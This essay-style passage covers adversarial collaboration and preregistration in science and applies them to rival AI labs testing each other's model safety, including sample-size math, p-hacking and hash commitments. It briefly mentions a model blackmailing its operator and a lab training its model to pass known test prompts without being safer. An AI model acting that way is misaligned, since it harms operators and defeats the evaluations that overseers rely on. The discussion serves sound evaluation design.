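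In *Income and emotional well-being* (2023), Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers began by accepting that both of their earlier findings were real: Kahneman's, that happiness levels off above a certain income, and Killingsworth's, that it keeps rising. Killingsworth's data were more sensitive, so a real plateau should appear somewhere in them. They guessed that it applied only to an unhappy minority. To predict where it should start, they adjusted the threshold from Kahneman's 2010 study for inflation. This gave about $97,000, so they compared incomes below and above $100,000.

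They found the plateau where they had predicted it. At the 15th percentile of happiness (the level that the least happy 15% of people fall below), the slope of happiness against the logarithm of income was 1.90 below $100,000 and 0.34 above it, too small to distinguish from zero. At the 30th percentile, the slope fell only slightly, from 1.33 to 1.21. Near the top of the happiness distribution, happiness rose faster with income above $100,000 than below it.

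They also explained why each side had gone wrong. The 2010 survey asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether people had felt enjoyment during much of the previous day. Well-off people gave the happy answer so often, scoring 89% of the maximum, that the questions could not distinguish degrees of happiness and in effect measured unhappiness. Killingsworth had looked only at averages, in which the flattening at the bottom and the acceleration at the top roughly cancelled out.

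This agreement is a little less impressive than it sounds. The team collected no new data, and Killingsworth, a party to the dispute, did the analysis himself. Deaton took no part, and according to a note in the article, readers should not assume that he agrees. The effects are also small, with a correlation of only 0.09 between income and average happiness.

Averages could lead labs to argue over two claims that are both true. Suppose Lab B's model complies with harmful requests more often than Lab A's, but only when the request is in the past tense. Lab A could truthfully say that Lab B's model is less safe overall, while Lab B could truthfully say that its model is just as safe on nearly every kind of request. The labs would save time by first checking whether both statements were true. Logie (2023), in *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory*, gives a similar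 warning about research on short-term memory, where people use different strategies for the same task and an average can mislead.

### A careful test that did not produce a verdict

The Cogitate consortium, a group of neuroscientists, followed nearly all of this advice when it tested two theories of consciousness against each other, but it still did not settle the dispute. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, and that the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is especially important in this process. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a network's capacity to influence itself, and its proponents expect the relevant network to be mainly at the back of the brain.

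Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues published the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions* (2023), two years before the results. Lucia Melloni, one of the project's leaders, considers it essential that the adversaries agree beforehand that the methods are good and that they will change their minds if the results go against them (Templeton World Charity Foundation, *How Adversarial Collaboration Makes Better Science Better Scientists*).

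Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) reported the results in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. Researchers committed to neither theory recorded the brain activity of 256 people looking at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. They used three recording methods, including electrodes inside the brains of 34 patients, and at least two laboratories collected data with each method. They adjusted their analyses on a third of the sample and ran the final tests on the rest.

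The theories made clearly different predictions about timing. According to workspace theory, the prefrontal cortex should show a burst of activity when the picture appears and another when it disappears. According to integrated information theory, areas at the back of the brain should stay active and synchronized with one another for as long as the picture is visible.

Each theory's supporters had made a prediction that failed. The prefrontal cortex responded when a picture appeared, but none of the 655 electrodes there recorded the expected pair of bursts. Areas at the back did stay active, as integrated information theory predicts, but the researchers did not find the lasting synchronization. The researchers declined to name a winner, and the neutral researchers and the supporters of each theory wrote separate discussions. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a later commentary, notes that supporters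 of workspace theory have since published their own reading of the data.

The agreement still let theorists explain away a bad result in several ways. Both theories have a mathematical or computational core that is hard to test, so the consortium tested claims about where and when activity occurs in the brain. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledged that a theorist could revise those claims and keep the core. Supporters of integrated information theory could also attribute the missing synchronization to sparse electrode coverage, since only 12 of the electrodes used in that analysis were in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. The consortium also had no formal way to combine results from different measurements into one judgment, and Ferrante and colleagues wrote that the field urgently needs one.

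The argument outside the consortium was angrier. After the team announced early results in 2023, more than 100 researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience and objecting in particular to news coverage that treated it as a leading theory. People outside the agreement did not feel bound by its terms, including the assumption that these two theories were the ones worth testing. The work continues with *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026), which sets out a plan for testing the same two theories in monkeys and mice.

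Labs could run into the same trouble if they agreed on twenty tests without saying how to combine the results. If Lab B's model did worse on seven and better on four, each lab would emphasize the results it liked. The labs need to decide in advance which tests could refute the claim and how much each one counts.

### Who runs the test, and who accepted it

Parapsychology has some of the most careful adversarial collaborations, because its believers and skeptics trust each other's results so little. In the 1990s Richard Wiseman, a skeptic, and Marilyn Schlitz, a believer, tested whether people can sense that someone is staring at them. A volunteer sat alone, with sensors recording their skin response, while an experimenter in another room watched them over a video link at some times and looked away at others. Wiseman and Schlitz used the same rooms, equipment, procedure and pool of volunteers.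 Schlitz's volunteers appeared to react to her stare, but Wiseman's did not react to his. In a larger joint study, published in 2006, neither found an effect.

Nobody has shown what caused the earlier difference. It could have been chance, since the samples were small, or how each experimenter treated the volunteers. Either way, sharing a written procedure did not make the two testers interchangeable. This matters for AI evaluations in which a person or an automated agent improvises over many turns to draw out bad behavior. If each lab tests only the other's model, nobody can tell whether a difference in results comes from the models or the testers, so both labs would need to run the test on both models.

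Ego depletion is the idea that using self-control leaves people with less of it for a while. In 2016 Martin Hagger and colleagues tested the idea in 23 laboratories with more than 2,000 participants and found an effect close to zero. Roy Baumeister and Kathleen Vohs, two of its leading proponents, objected that the task required participants to resist a habit but skipped the step in which they form it. The organizers had consulted Baumeister about the design, which is weaker than getting a written commitment to accept the result.

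Vohs then led her own test in 36 laboratories with more than 3,500 participants, using procedures that proponents helped to choose. The results, published in 2021, again showed an effect close to zero. Supporters of the theory would have found the same experiment much easier to dismiss if critics had run it. The field might have saved five years if proponents had signed off on the first design.

The Transparent Psi Project did get agreement first. In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem had reported that people could guess which of two curtains hid an erotic picture about 53% of the time, even though a computer chose the position only after they had guessed. Zoltan Kekecs and colleagues assembled a panel of believers and skeptics, who agreed on the design of a repeat and on what the possible results would mean. Ten laboratories tested more than 2,000 people. The software deposited the data in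 a public archive as they arrived, so nobody could secretly drop unfavorable results. In the results published in 2023, 49.89% of the guesses were correct. Some believers may remain unconvinced, but they can't easily say that the skeptics chose a bad test or hid favorable results.

### How often people change their minds

In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) asked participants in such collaborations how their projects had gone. They contacted 87 people from 18 collaborations, and 29 people from 13 of those collaborations replied. About 34% of respondents said that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said that nobody's had, and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

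No respondent thought the results favored the other side, and five complained that their adversary hadn't moved far enough. Unless every dispute ended in a draw, either some respondents misjudged the evidence or the losers didn't reply. One arbiter offered a kinder explanation, that the results usually showed both sides had been exaggerating.

Researchers in a long-running dispute over short-term memory reached a similar view. Doherty, Belletier and colleagues (2018), in *Dual-Task Costs in Working Memory*, reported four experiments designed by supporters of three rival theories, who disagreed about how much a second task interferes with remembering. In 2020 Nelson Cowan, one of the rivals, and his collaborators looked back on several years of this work and thought the method would not usually persuade senior researchers to give up a favorite theory. Kahneman put this more strongly in *Adversarial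 Collaboration*, a lecture on the method, saying "People don't change their minds." The memory experiments did push the theories closer together, because their supporters now had to explain the same results.

The Forecasting Research Institute tried the approach on a dispute about AI. In a study published in 2024, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics spent about eight weeks examining their disagreement. At the start, the typical member of the worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, and the typical skeptic put it at 0.1%. By the end, the worried group's figure had fallen to 20% and the skeptics' had barely changed. The two groups looked for events before 2030 that would bring their views closer, but the best they found would have closed only a small part of the gap. Much of the dispute was about what happens over many decades, which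 no test can settle soon.

These projects, then, have a poor record of changing participants' minds, but survey respondents were much happier with the quality of the research. None rated the joint project below their other work, and most rated it higher. Twenty-seven of the 29 would do it again, though nine of those would want the right partner or the right question. Several said that the planning took longer than usual but prevented arguments later. These benefits don't depend on either side admitting it was wrong. A company choosing between two AI models can use a fair result even if the losing lab doesn't concede.

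The published record probably makes the method look better than it is. Everyone who replied to Isch and colleagues had finished or nearly finished a collaboration. The team identified one project that had broken down, with the two sides publishing separately, but nobody from a failed project replied. Others will have collapsed without leaving any trace. So we can't learn from the survey how often adversaries walk away, which is what two rival companies would most like to know before they start. OpenAI and Anthropic walked away from a draft contract in 2026, and outsiders know only because a reporter found out.

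### What the successful cases had in common

The disputes that made the most progress were about narrow claims. Latham and Erez asked whether assigned goals work as well as shared ones. Bem's critics and defenders asked whether guesses were right more than 50% of the time. The consciousness researchers and the AI forecasters were trying to learn about something much larger than they could measure, which gave everyone room to reinterpret a disappointing result.

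Having predictions that could not both be true also helped. Hertwig and Kahneman both expected no conjunction effect for the wording "bank tellers who are feminists", so no result there could favor one over the other. (The effect appeared in the first experiment anyway.) They disagreed only about the "and are" wording, and they were right to concentrate on it.

Accepting the test beforehand mattered most when the result was unwelcome, as in the ego depletion case. A trusted third party seems to help too, though the evidence is mostly testimony. Arbiters told Isch and colleagues about pausing heated meetings and negotiating with the two sides in separate email threads. One kept herself from knowing which experimental condition was which until she had analyzed the data and written the results.

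But Cogitate also had conflicting predictions, a test both sides had accepted and a neutral team, so these features do not guarantee an answer. The income and goal-setting disputes had the further advantage that both original findings turned out to be correct under different conditions, so neither side had to lose. The same will sometimes be true when labs disagree because of a scaffold or a setting, but when the question is whose model is safer, one of them may simply be wrong.

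### Writing a claim that two labs could test

Suppose Lab A believes that Lab B's model is less safe than its own. No test result could refute this, because Lab A could always point to another kind of safety. The labs could instead test the narrower claim that, on an agreed set of 2,000 harmful requests, Lab B's model complies at least 5 percentage points more often than Lab A's. Lab A predicts a gap of 8 points, and Lab B predicts none. Because the 5-point threshold falls between these predictions, only one lab can be right about the claim.

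The set of requests has to be large enough to distinguish the two predictions. If both models comply about 10% of the time and the requests are independent, the 95% margin of error on the gap is roughly 1.96 × √(2 × 0.1 × 0.9 / n), where n is the number of requests. With 100 requests, the margin is about 8 points, so the measured gap could easily be 5 points when the true gap is zero. With 2,000 requests, it is just under 2 points.

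The labs can then agree on what they would conclude from each possible result before they run any tests. In each row below, Lab A's model complies with 10% of the requests.

| Lab B's model complies with | Gap and margin of error | What both labs will write |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 1 point, ±1.9 | The test refuted Lab A's claim |
| 16% | 6 points, ±2.1 | The test did not settle the claim |
| 18% | 8 points, ±2.1 | The test supported Lab A's claim |

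Lab A earlier described the figures in the top row as "10% more often". Under this agreement, Lab A would have to report that its claim had failed. The middle row is inconclusive because the true gap could plausibly be above or below 5 points. Each lab could then propose one further test, following the protocol from 2001.

Most of the negotiation would be about the words "agreed", "harmful" and "complies". Each lab could strike out requests that only one company's policy forbids, such as the historical question about racist tactics that counted against Claude in 2025. They could settle what complying means by marking a few dozen sample answers together and discussing every disagreement. They would also argue about the 5-point margin, since Lab B would prefer a larger one. Applying the margin in both directions would make that argument fairer, so that Lab A's model would count as worse if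 it complied 5 points more often. Neither lab would then know which of them the margin would protect, so neither would want to set it absurdly high or low.

A claim this narrow leaves a lot out. Lab B's model could do well on the 2,000 requests and still blackmail its operator. Much of Anthropic's work in 2025 was a search for bad behavior nobody had predicted, and a rule that testers may check only agreed claims would have prevented that search. Labs could keep such searches separate from tests of agreed claims and publish what they find as leads. They could then write a precise claim about any serious lead and test it together.

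Two companies that would both rather avoid bad news could also go easy on each other by picking a harmless dispute. Isch and colleagues suggest that journals or other organizations could identify scientific conflicts and assemble the teams. For AI, a government institute or a group of outside researchers could choose the claims instead, starting with results on which the labs' reports disagree.

### What scholars risk and what labs risk

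A scholar who loses an adversarial collaboration suffers some embarrassment but still gets a publication, possibly a prominent one. A lab that loses might face a headline saying that its model is less safe, possibly just before a stock market listing. A lab also gains less by conceding gracefully, because investors are unlikely to admire a company for admitting a mistake the way colleagues may admire a psychologist.

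The advice in the literature is mostly about character. SIOP's retrospective recommends choosing people who can admit they may be wrong and who do not dislike each other, and the participants surveyed by Isch and colleagues advised choosing one's adversary carefully. A lab can choose which of its researchers to send, and the right people would probably make a difference. But it has only a few possible adversaries, and its researchers may not have the final say over what it publishes. The survey's respondents also recommended involving junior scholars because they are less attached to the old theories, but junior employees at an AI company may own shares in it, which would give them a stake in the results.

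Time is a more practical difficulty. Cogitate published its results more than two years after its plan. OpenAI launched GPT-5 about a month after the 2025 tests ended. A dispute about a model is worth settling only while people still use that model, so labs would have to agree on a claim within weeks. They have an advantage over psychologists, because sending 2,000 requests to a model takes hours and a follow-up test costs little.

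Each lab can say what it would do if the test went against it. Lab B could promise that if the test supports Lab A's claim, it will put the result in its model's safety documentation and invite Lab A to repeat the test after a fix. Lab A could promise to stop making the claim to customers if the test refutes it. Outsiders could then check whether each lab kept its promise. Asking the labs what would change their minds may not be very meaningful, and outsiders couldn't check whether their minds had changed.

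## Fixing the tests and the analysis before the runs

Two labs that agree on which claim to test can still reach different conclusions, because many choices remain open, including the requests, the settings, the grader and how to handle blank answers. A tester who makes these choices after seeing some results can steer the outcome, often without noticing. Preregistration requires the tester to record these choices before the runs.

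### What goes into the plan

Suppose Lab A and Lab B start by asking whether their models comply with harmful requests at different rates. Their plan might look like this.

| Part of the plan | Example |
|---|---|
| Model versions | The full version identifier of each model |
| Test items | 301 scenarios, each worded in five ways |
| Number of runs | One response from each model to each of the 1,505 prompts |
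| Settings | System prompt, reasoning mode, length limit and temperature (how much randomness goes into an answer) |
| Grader | One named model version with a fixed marking guide |
| Exclusions | Rerun a blank answer once, then leave it out; void the test if more than 2% are blank |
| Main measure | The share of valid responses that comply |
| Threshold | Count a difference only if chance would produce one as large less than 5% of the time |
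| Conclusion | "Model A complied more often", "Model B complied more often" or "The test found no reliable difference" |

Some recent AI studies have specified their tests in this much detail. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) compared models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The study's software checked the model's identifier after every request and stopped if it had changed. It requested a temperature of 0, and where a company did not offer that setting, it recorded the request and used the default. Rival labs need fallback rules like this because their APIs differ. The plan for *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) named the graphics card and its driver, and allowed one change of hardware before a set point. A lab testing a rival's model over an API cannot check such details, so the rival would have to vouch for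 them.

Excluding answers from the analysis can change a result. *IatroBench* (2026) tests how much harm models do by leaving things out of medical answers. The researchers registered a plan to exclude blank answers, but then gave GPT-5.2's blank answers a harm score of 4. Under the registered rules, five of the six models exceeded the threshold for harm and GPT-5.2 fell just short. Readers know this because the researchers published a table comparing each registered test with the one they ran.

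Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, offer a fill-in template for experiments with language models. In their study, they reran each invalid answer once, dropped it if it failed again, and discarded any model with more than half its answers invalid. Rival labs should set a much lower limit, because if a model tends to return errors on the most dangerous prompts, dropping those answers would remove the cases that matter most.

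Agreeing on the wording of the conclusion in advance is unusual but takes little work. Two companies would find it much harder to agree once they knew which of them the wording would embarrass. Before scoring its final test, *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of what language models say about themselves, wrote replacement text for every way a claim could fail. One claim did fail, when an effect of 0.22 in the development data came out as −0.01 in the final test.

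### What free choice does to the results

Suppose two models are equally safe and a lab runs 20 independent tests on them, each at the 5% significance level. Each test has a 5% chance of showing a false difference and a 95% chance of correctly showing none. The chance that all 20 correctly show none is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the lab has about a 64% chance of finding at least one false difference.

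On average, half of these false alarms will make the rival look worse. The chance of at least one such result in 20 tests is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. A lab that runs 20 tests and publishes the most interesting one will therefore often have something bad to report about an equally safe rival.

Real tests overlap, which lowers these figures, but a tester can also vary the settings within each test. Thomas and colleagues gave models 100 scientific peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, and asked which ones AI had written. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attributed none of them to AI in all eight setups that showed it one review at a time. In the three setups that showed it ten at once, it attributed between 11 and 13 of the 100 to AI. A researcher who wanted to show that AI was writing peer reviews could run both kinds of setup and report only the second. Statisticians call this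 p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives a significant result.

The labs can correct for the number of tests by dividing the 5% threshold by 20, which gives each test a threshold of 0.25%. This brings the chance of any false alarm back to about 5%. Or they can name one main test in the plan and treat the other 19 as secondary. Naming one test is usually better because a stricter threshold requires a lot more data.

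### How many responses the test needs

Suppose Lab A's model complies with 10% of harmful requests and Lab B's with 15%. The labs want 80% power, meaning that their test should detect a difference of this size four times out of five. The usual formula for the number of independent responses needed from each model is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold, because 5% of a bell curve lies more than 1.96 standard deviations from the center. The 0.84 comes from the power, because 80% of a bell curve lies below a point 0.84 standard deviations above the center. The square of their sum is 7.84. The term in square brackets measures how much the results vary by chance, and equals 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.2175. The bottom of the fraction is the gap squared, 0.05² = 0.0025. The formula gives 7.84 × 0.2175 / 0.0025 ≈ 682.1, so the labs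 need 683 responses from each model. With the stricter 0.25% threshold, they would need about 1,300 from each.

Two labs can go easy on each other by running a test that is too small. With 100 responses from each model, they would detect this difference only about 19% of the time. Labs that wanted to avoid bad news could preregister the small test, follow their plan perfectly, and truthfully report no significant difference. The plan should therefore include the power calculation as well as the sample size.

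The figure of 683 holds only if the responses are independent, but testers often reword one scenario in several ways. A model that refuses to explain how to pick a lock will probably also refuse when the question is in French, so the second answer adds less information than the first. Statisticians measure this overlap with a correlation that runs from 0, when the answers are unrelated, to 1, when they are always the same. If each scenario has m wordings and the correlation is r, testers need 1 + (m − 1) × r times as many responses.

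With five wordings and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2. The labs then need 683 × 2.2 ≈ 1,503 responses from each model, which rounds up to 301 scenarios and 1,505 responses. The 0.3 is an assumption that they should check on older models before filing the plan. If the correlation were 0.5, they would need 410 scenarios.

In OpenAI's 2025 jailbreak test, each model gave roughly 1,200 answers to 60 questions put in different disguises. If answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.3, the 1,200 were only as informative as about 179 independent ones. Adding questions would have improved the comparison much more than adding disguises.

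If both models tend to fail on the same prompts, an analysis that compares them prompt by prompt will need fewer responses, so 1,505 is a conservative figure. A stronger claim, such as Lab A's earlier one that the gap is at least 5 points, needs more. If the true rates are 10% and 18%, the gap exceeds 5 points by only 3, and putting 0.03² in the formula's denominator gives about 2,070 independent requests, close to the 2,000 suggested earlier.

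### Leaving room for exploration

Open-ended searches like Anthropic's in 2025 don't fit a plan of this kind, but labs should still run them, as long as they label the work as exploratory. The label separates it from confirmatory tests, which check a claim fixed in advance.

Exploration can show that a behavior is possible, and one genuine transcript of a model explaining how to build a bomb is enough to show that the model can do so. Exploration can't show how often the model does this or whether a competitor's model does it more, because the tester steered each conversation toward harmful answers and may have pushed one model harder than the other. A follow-up test of the suspected fault needs new scenarios, because reusing the conversations that prompted the suspicion would count the same evidence twice.

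A plan can still limit what exploratory testing hides. The labs can agree to spend the same number of hours or tokens on each model and to report how many attempts each failure took. They also need a dated list of the confirmatory tests. Without one, a lab could relabel a test as exploratory after seeing a disappointing result, or relabel a lucky discovery as confirmatory.

### Whether preregistration works

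*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a benefit on their main outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 published from 2000 onward. All of the later trials had registered before publication, and none of the earlier ones had.

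Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. If their researchers had been free to choose the main outcome afterward, about half of the trials might have reported success. This is good evidence that registration kept researchers from switching to a more favorable outcome. But every trial after 2000 registered and none before it did, so anything else that changed around that time could also explain the drop. Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration was the cause. They mention, as other possible explanations, better routine care, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show an extra benefit, and the institute's closer involvement in running trials.

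*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) reports a similar contrast in psychology between ordinary articles and registered reports, which journals accept before the results exist. The first hypothesis succeeded in 96% of 152 ordinary articles but only 44% of 71 registered reports. A 96% success rate is hard to believe, since it would mean that psychologists are almost never wrong about what they will find. But researchers choose which format to use, and some of the gap may exist because they use registered reports for ideas they already doubt.

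Registered reports seem to be at least as interesting and as good as ordinary articles. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports with ordinary articles on similar topics. The researchers rated the registered reports higher for rigor and about the same for novelty.

Filing a plan without review has a weaker record. *Preregistration in practice* compared psychology studies that had won a prize or badge for preregistration with similar studies that had not preregistered. The preregistered studies had larger samples but just as many positive results.

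Evidence from economics may explain why. The field's main registry requires only a bare outline of a trial, and a detailed analysis plan is optional. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, collected 15,992 test results from 314 articles about randomized trials. Eighty-three of the trials were registered before they ended, and 44 of those had a detailed plan.

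Brodeur and colleagues looked for a surplus of results just past the threshold for significance, which suggests p-hacking or selective publication. Registration alone made no detectable difference. Among the registered trials, those with a detailed plan had about 10 percentage points fewer results just past the 5% threshold than those without one. The researchers also estimated that a significant result was 1.38 times as likely to be published as an insignificant one when the trial had a detailed plan, and 2.09 times as likely when it was registered without one.

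A footnote weakens this apparently clear evidence for detailed plans. Brodeur and colleagues found that the surplus was no smaller in trials with detailed plans than in trials that had never registered. Perhaps detailed plans help, or perhaps the researchers who registered without one were unusually prone to p-hacking. The comparison of detailed plans was also exploratory, because the team had not preregistered it.

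Richard Wiseman, the skeptic from the staring experiments, and Caroline Watt have studied a stricter kind of registry, which Watt helped set up for experiments on psychic ability. Reviewers check each confirmatory plan and ask for changes to almost all of them, and researchers cannot withdraw or hide a plan once testing starts. Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, report that registered experiments supported 16% of their hypotheses, while unregistered experiments in the same journals supported 46.6%. The registered rate is much closer to the roughly 5% that unbiased tests should produce if psychic ability doesn't exist. However, the two groups may have differed in other ways, and 13 of the 53 confirmatory studies had returned no results or stopped early.

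The best parallel to rival labs comes from drug companies, which often test their own product against a competitor's. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compared trials that had different funders but tested the same psychiatric drugs. Wyeth, the maker of the antidepressant Effexor, was the sole funder of 14 trials comparing it with Eli Lilly's Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12. It did better in only one of three trials with other funding. Across all the drugs, a drug looked 49% more effective when its maker was involved in the trial.

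Oostrom found little sign in the available data that companies had designed their trials differently. Most of the bias came from companies not publishing unfavorable trials. It shrank after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require registration before a trial enrolled patients. A 2007 US law on reporting results and a general move toward openness probably contributed too, so it is unclear how much of the drop was due to registration. Still, this is the kind of bias to expect from rival AI labs, and it fell when companies could no longer run trials in secret.

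### How plans fail

Researchers often depart from their preregistered plans without saying so. In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) examined early psychology articles that had earned a badge for preregistration. Of the 27 studies they could check in detail, two had followed their plans completely, one had disclosed every change, and 24 had at least one undisclosed change. Thirteen had undisclosed changes to the analysis, and 12 to the rules for excluding data. Claesen and colleagues gave researchers the benefit of the doubt in unclear cases, so the true numbers may be higher.

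Many of these changes were probably harmless. In one study, the researchers had planned to test 80 children but recruited one extra by mistake, and they told readers so. When researchers don't disclose a change, readers cannot judge whether it was harmless.

Other plans are too vague for anyone to tell whether they were followed. Claesen and colleagues set aside 11 of the 38 plans they found, either because they could not identify the final version or because it lacked basic details such as the analysis. Brodeur and colleagues found economists who had registered an outcome as broad as "health outcomes" when they could have specified the incidence of cardiac arrest. About a third of the results in the registered trials used outcomes that the registration did not mention. Two labs that registered a test of "harmful behavior" would leave themselves just as much freedom to choose what to measure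 later.

An embarrassing failure involved some of preregistration's best-known supporters. In *High replicability of newly-discovered social-behavioral findings is achievable*, Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues (2023) reported that 16 new findings tested by four laboratories held up at a high rate, and they credited practices such as preregistration. One author was the executive director of the Center for Open Science, which promotes preregistration.

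In *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, Bak-Coleman and Devezer pointed out that the project originally set out to study something else, and that the authors had not preregistered the analyses of replicability, although they claimed they had. The journal retracted the article in 2024, citing a "lack of preregistration for measures and analyses supporting the titular claim". In the blog post *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, Jessica (2024), one of the reviewers in the investigation, describes looking for the preregistrations of the pilot studies and finding only a handful. A plan protects readers only if somebody compares it with the final report. In this case, the records that exposed the problem had been available, but the article passed peer review anyway.

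Labs will sometimes have good reasons to change a plan, such as a broken API or a grader that marks polite refusals as failures, as OpenAI's did in 2025. They can leave the original plan untouched and add a dated amendment, signed by both labs, before anyone sees the affected scores. If they discover the problem only after seeing the scores, they should report the results with and without the change, so readers can see whether it affected who came out ahead.

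### Trials in AI research

van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021), in *Preregistering NLP Research*, proposed questionnaires for preregistering studies of language software. They preferred registered reports because they hoped to slow the field down. That is an awkward fit for labs that replace their models every few months. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) describes workshops in 2020 and 2021 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, where reviewers accepted papers before the experiments. It notes that ordinary preregistration is easier to arrange, because it needs only a third party to put a date on the plan. For rival labs, an arbiter could review the plan within days and commit to publishing the results, which would keep the main benefit of a registered report without the wait for a journal.

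By 2026, some researchers were preregistering individual AI experiments, with mixed discipline. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026), a study of ways to shrink language models, reports that the team put its plans in a public code repository before each pilot. The team had also written a program to enforce this rule, but later found no evidence that it had ever run. Labs would need the arbiter to check such safeguards and to date the plan, since researchers can set the dates on their own repository entries.

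Thomas and colleagues set out to solve a more basic problem in AI evaluation. Preregistration works best when the data do not exist yet. A drug company can't find out how a trial will end before enrolling any patients, but a lab can run a whole test on a rival's public model before filing its plan. Even if the plan were exact and the lab followed it fully, that would not prove the lab wrote it without knowing the results.

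Thomas and colleagues suggest filing the test plan before the model exists. Researchers would perfect their method on current models, specify which future models qualify, and run the test on the first qualifying model released. To try this, the team gave models two tasks with known answers and looked for setups that produced a false result. In the peer-review task, 17 of 23 such setups (73.9%) stopped producing a false result on the next model. In the other task, where models judged which of two days' food had fewer calories, 32 of 44 did (72.7%). The team then preregistered its own experiment on March 25, 2026. The first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later, and six of the seven setups that had produced a false result on its predecessor no longer did so on the new model.

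The food result is less impressive than it looks, because many of the misleading setups were probably flukes. The true answer was 50%, and the researchers counted a setup as misleading if it gave 53% or more on 100 items. A model guessing at random would reach that about three times in ten, so about seven in ten flukes would disappear on a second try. But filing early also helps against flukes, since a lab choosing among 20 tests is mostly choosing among flukes.

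Rival labs could use this method by filing a plan for testing each other's next major release. The protection might be weaker, because each new model would come from the same company as its predecessor and may share its quirks. When Thomas and colleagues looked at one company at a time, the protection rate was still at least 50%, but they had few cases. If a lab must test a model that is already public, it can at least declare in writing what it has already run.

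### Keeping the tests secret from the owner

If the labs publish the full plan early, a model's owner can train it to refuse the test prompts, and the model will then pass without being any safer in general. The labs therefore need to prove that the plan is fixed without revealing the prompts.

A cryptographic hash lets Lab A show that it fixed its plan before the test, without revealing the plan early. SHA-256, a standard hash method, turns any file into a string of 64 characters. Changing one comma produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same string. Lab A publishes the string before the test and the plan afterward. Anyone can then run the plan through SHA-256 and check that the strings match.

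For *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), a study of how AI systems should handle conflicting information, the researchers hashed their system, data, scoring program and hypotheses in October 2026, before producing any results, and ran each test once. After finding a measurement flaw in earlier tests, they filed a separate amendment before reading any answers from the last test. The paper prints only the first 16 characters of each hash. That is enough to identify a file, but rival labs should publish all 64, because a cheat could prepare two different plans with the same first 16 characters in a few billion attempts, which is easy for a modern computer.

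A hash proves that a file existed by a certain date, but not that it was the only one. Lab A could hash 20 plans, each naming a different main test, then run all 20 tests and reveal only the plan that made Lab B look worst. That would bring back the 40% chance of a false result against an equally safe rival, and the hash would make the result look honest. To prevent this, both labs can sign a single hash, publish it in one agreed place and treat any other plan as void. A hash also can't show whether the lab had already run the tests, whether it followed the plan or whether the plan was any good. If the plan is short enough to guess, the model's owner could hash guesses until one matched, so the tester should add a long random string to the file before hashing it.

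Giving the plan to an arbiter solves several of these problems. The arbiter can refuse a second plan, send back a vague one and compare the final report with the original plan. The arbiter can also remove unfair prompts without showing them to the owner, if the labs have agreed on what makes a prompt unfair. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI tests, asks whether developers published their criteria for choosing and excluding tasks before building the test. An owner could approve criteria like these and a few sample prompts without seeing the rest. But the arbiter needs technical skill, costs money and might leak the prompts. Publishing a hash of the plan as well protects both labs if one later accuses the arbiter of altering it.

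The labs could instead build a large pool of scenarios together and draw the test from it at random. Suppose they agree on 10,000 scenarios, and the arbiter draws 301 after the owner has named the exact model version. Neither lab can cherry-pick the scenarios, and neither has to rely on the other's judgment about which ones to use. If the owner secretly trains its model on 1,000 scenarios from the pool, only about 30 of the 301 will be affected. But an owner that trains on the whole pool could affect every test scenario, so the labs would still need to keep part of the pool secret. They would also have to write 10,000 good scenarios instead of 301.

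This secrecy ends when the test starts, because every prompt sent through an API passes through the owner's computers. In the 2026 draft contract, each company promised to keep none of the other's data, but a tester would have trouble checking that. It is safest to run the whole test within a day or two on one fixed version of the model, and to assume afterward that the owner has seen the prompts. The tester should also finish the agreed test before exploring the same subject, because exploratory prompts would warn the owner.

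After the runs, the labs can publish the plan, the amendments and most of the prompts. Prompts about making weapons should stay with the arbiter, who could show them to a government institute. Publishing a prompt also makes it less useful for later tests, since future models may train on it. The labs could instead release only a random fifth of the scenarios, about 60 of the 301, and keep the others for checking the same model after a fix. Readers could judge the test's quality from that sample, though they would have to trust the arbiter's word that the hidden scenarios were similar.

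## Giving the rival's model a fair run

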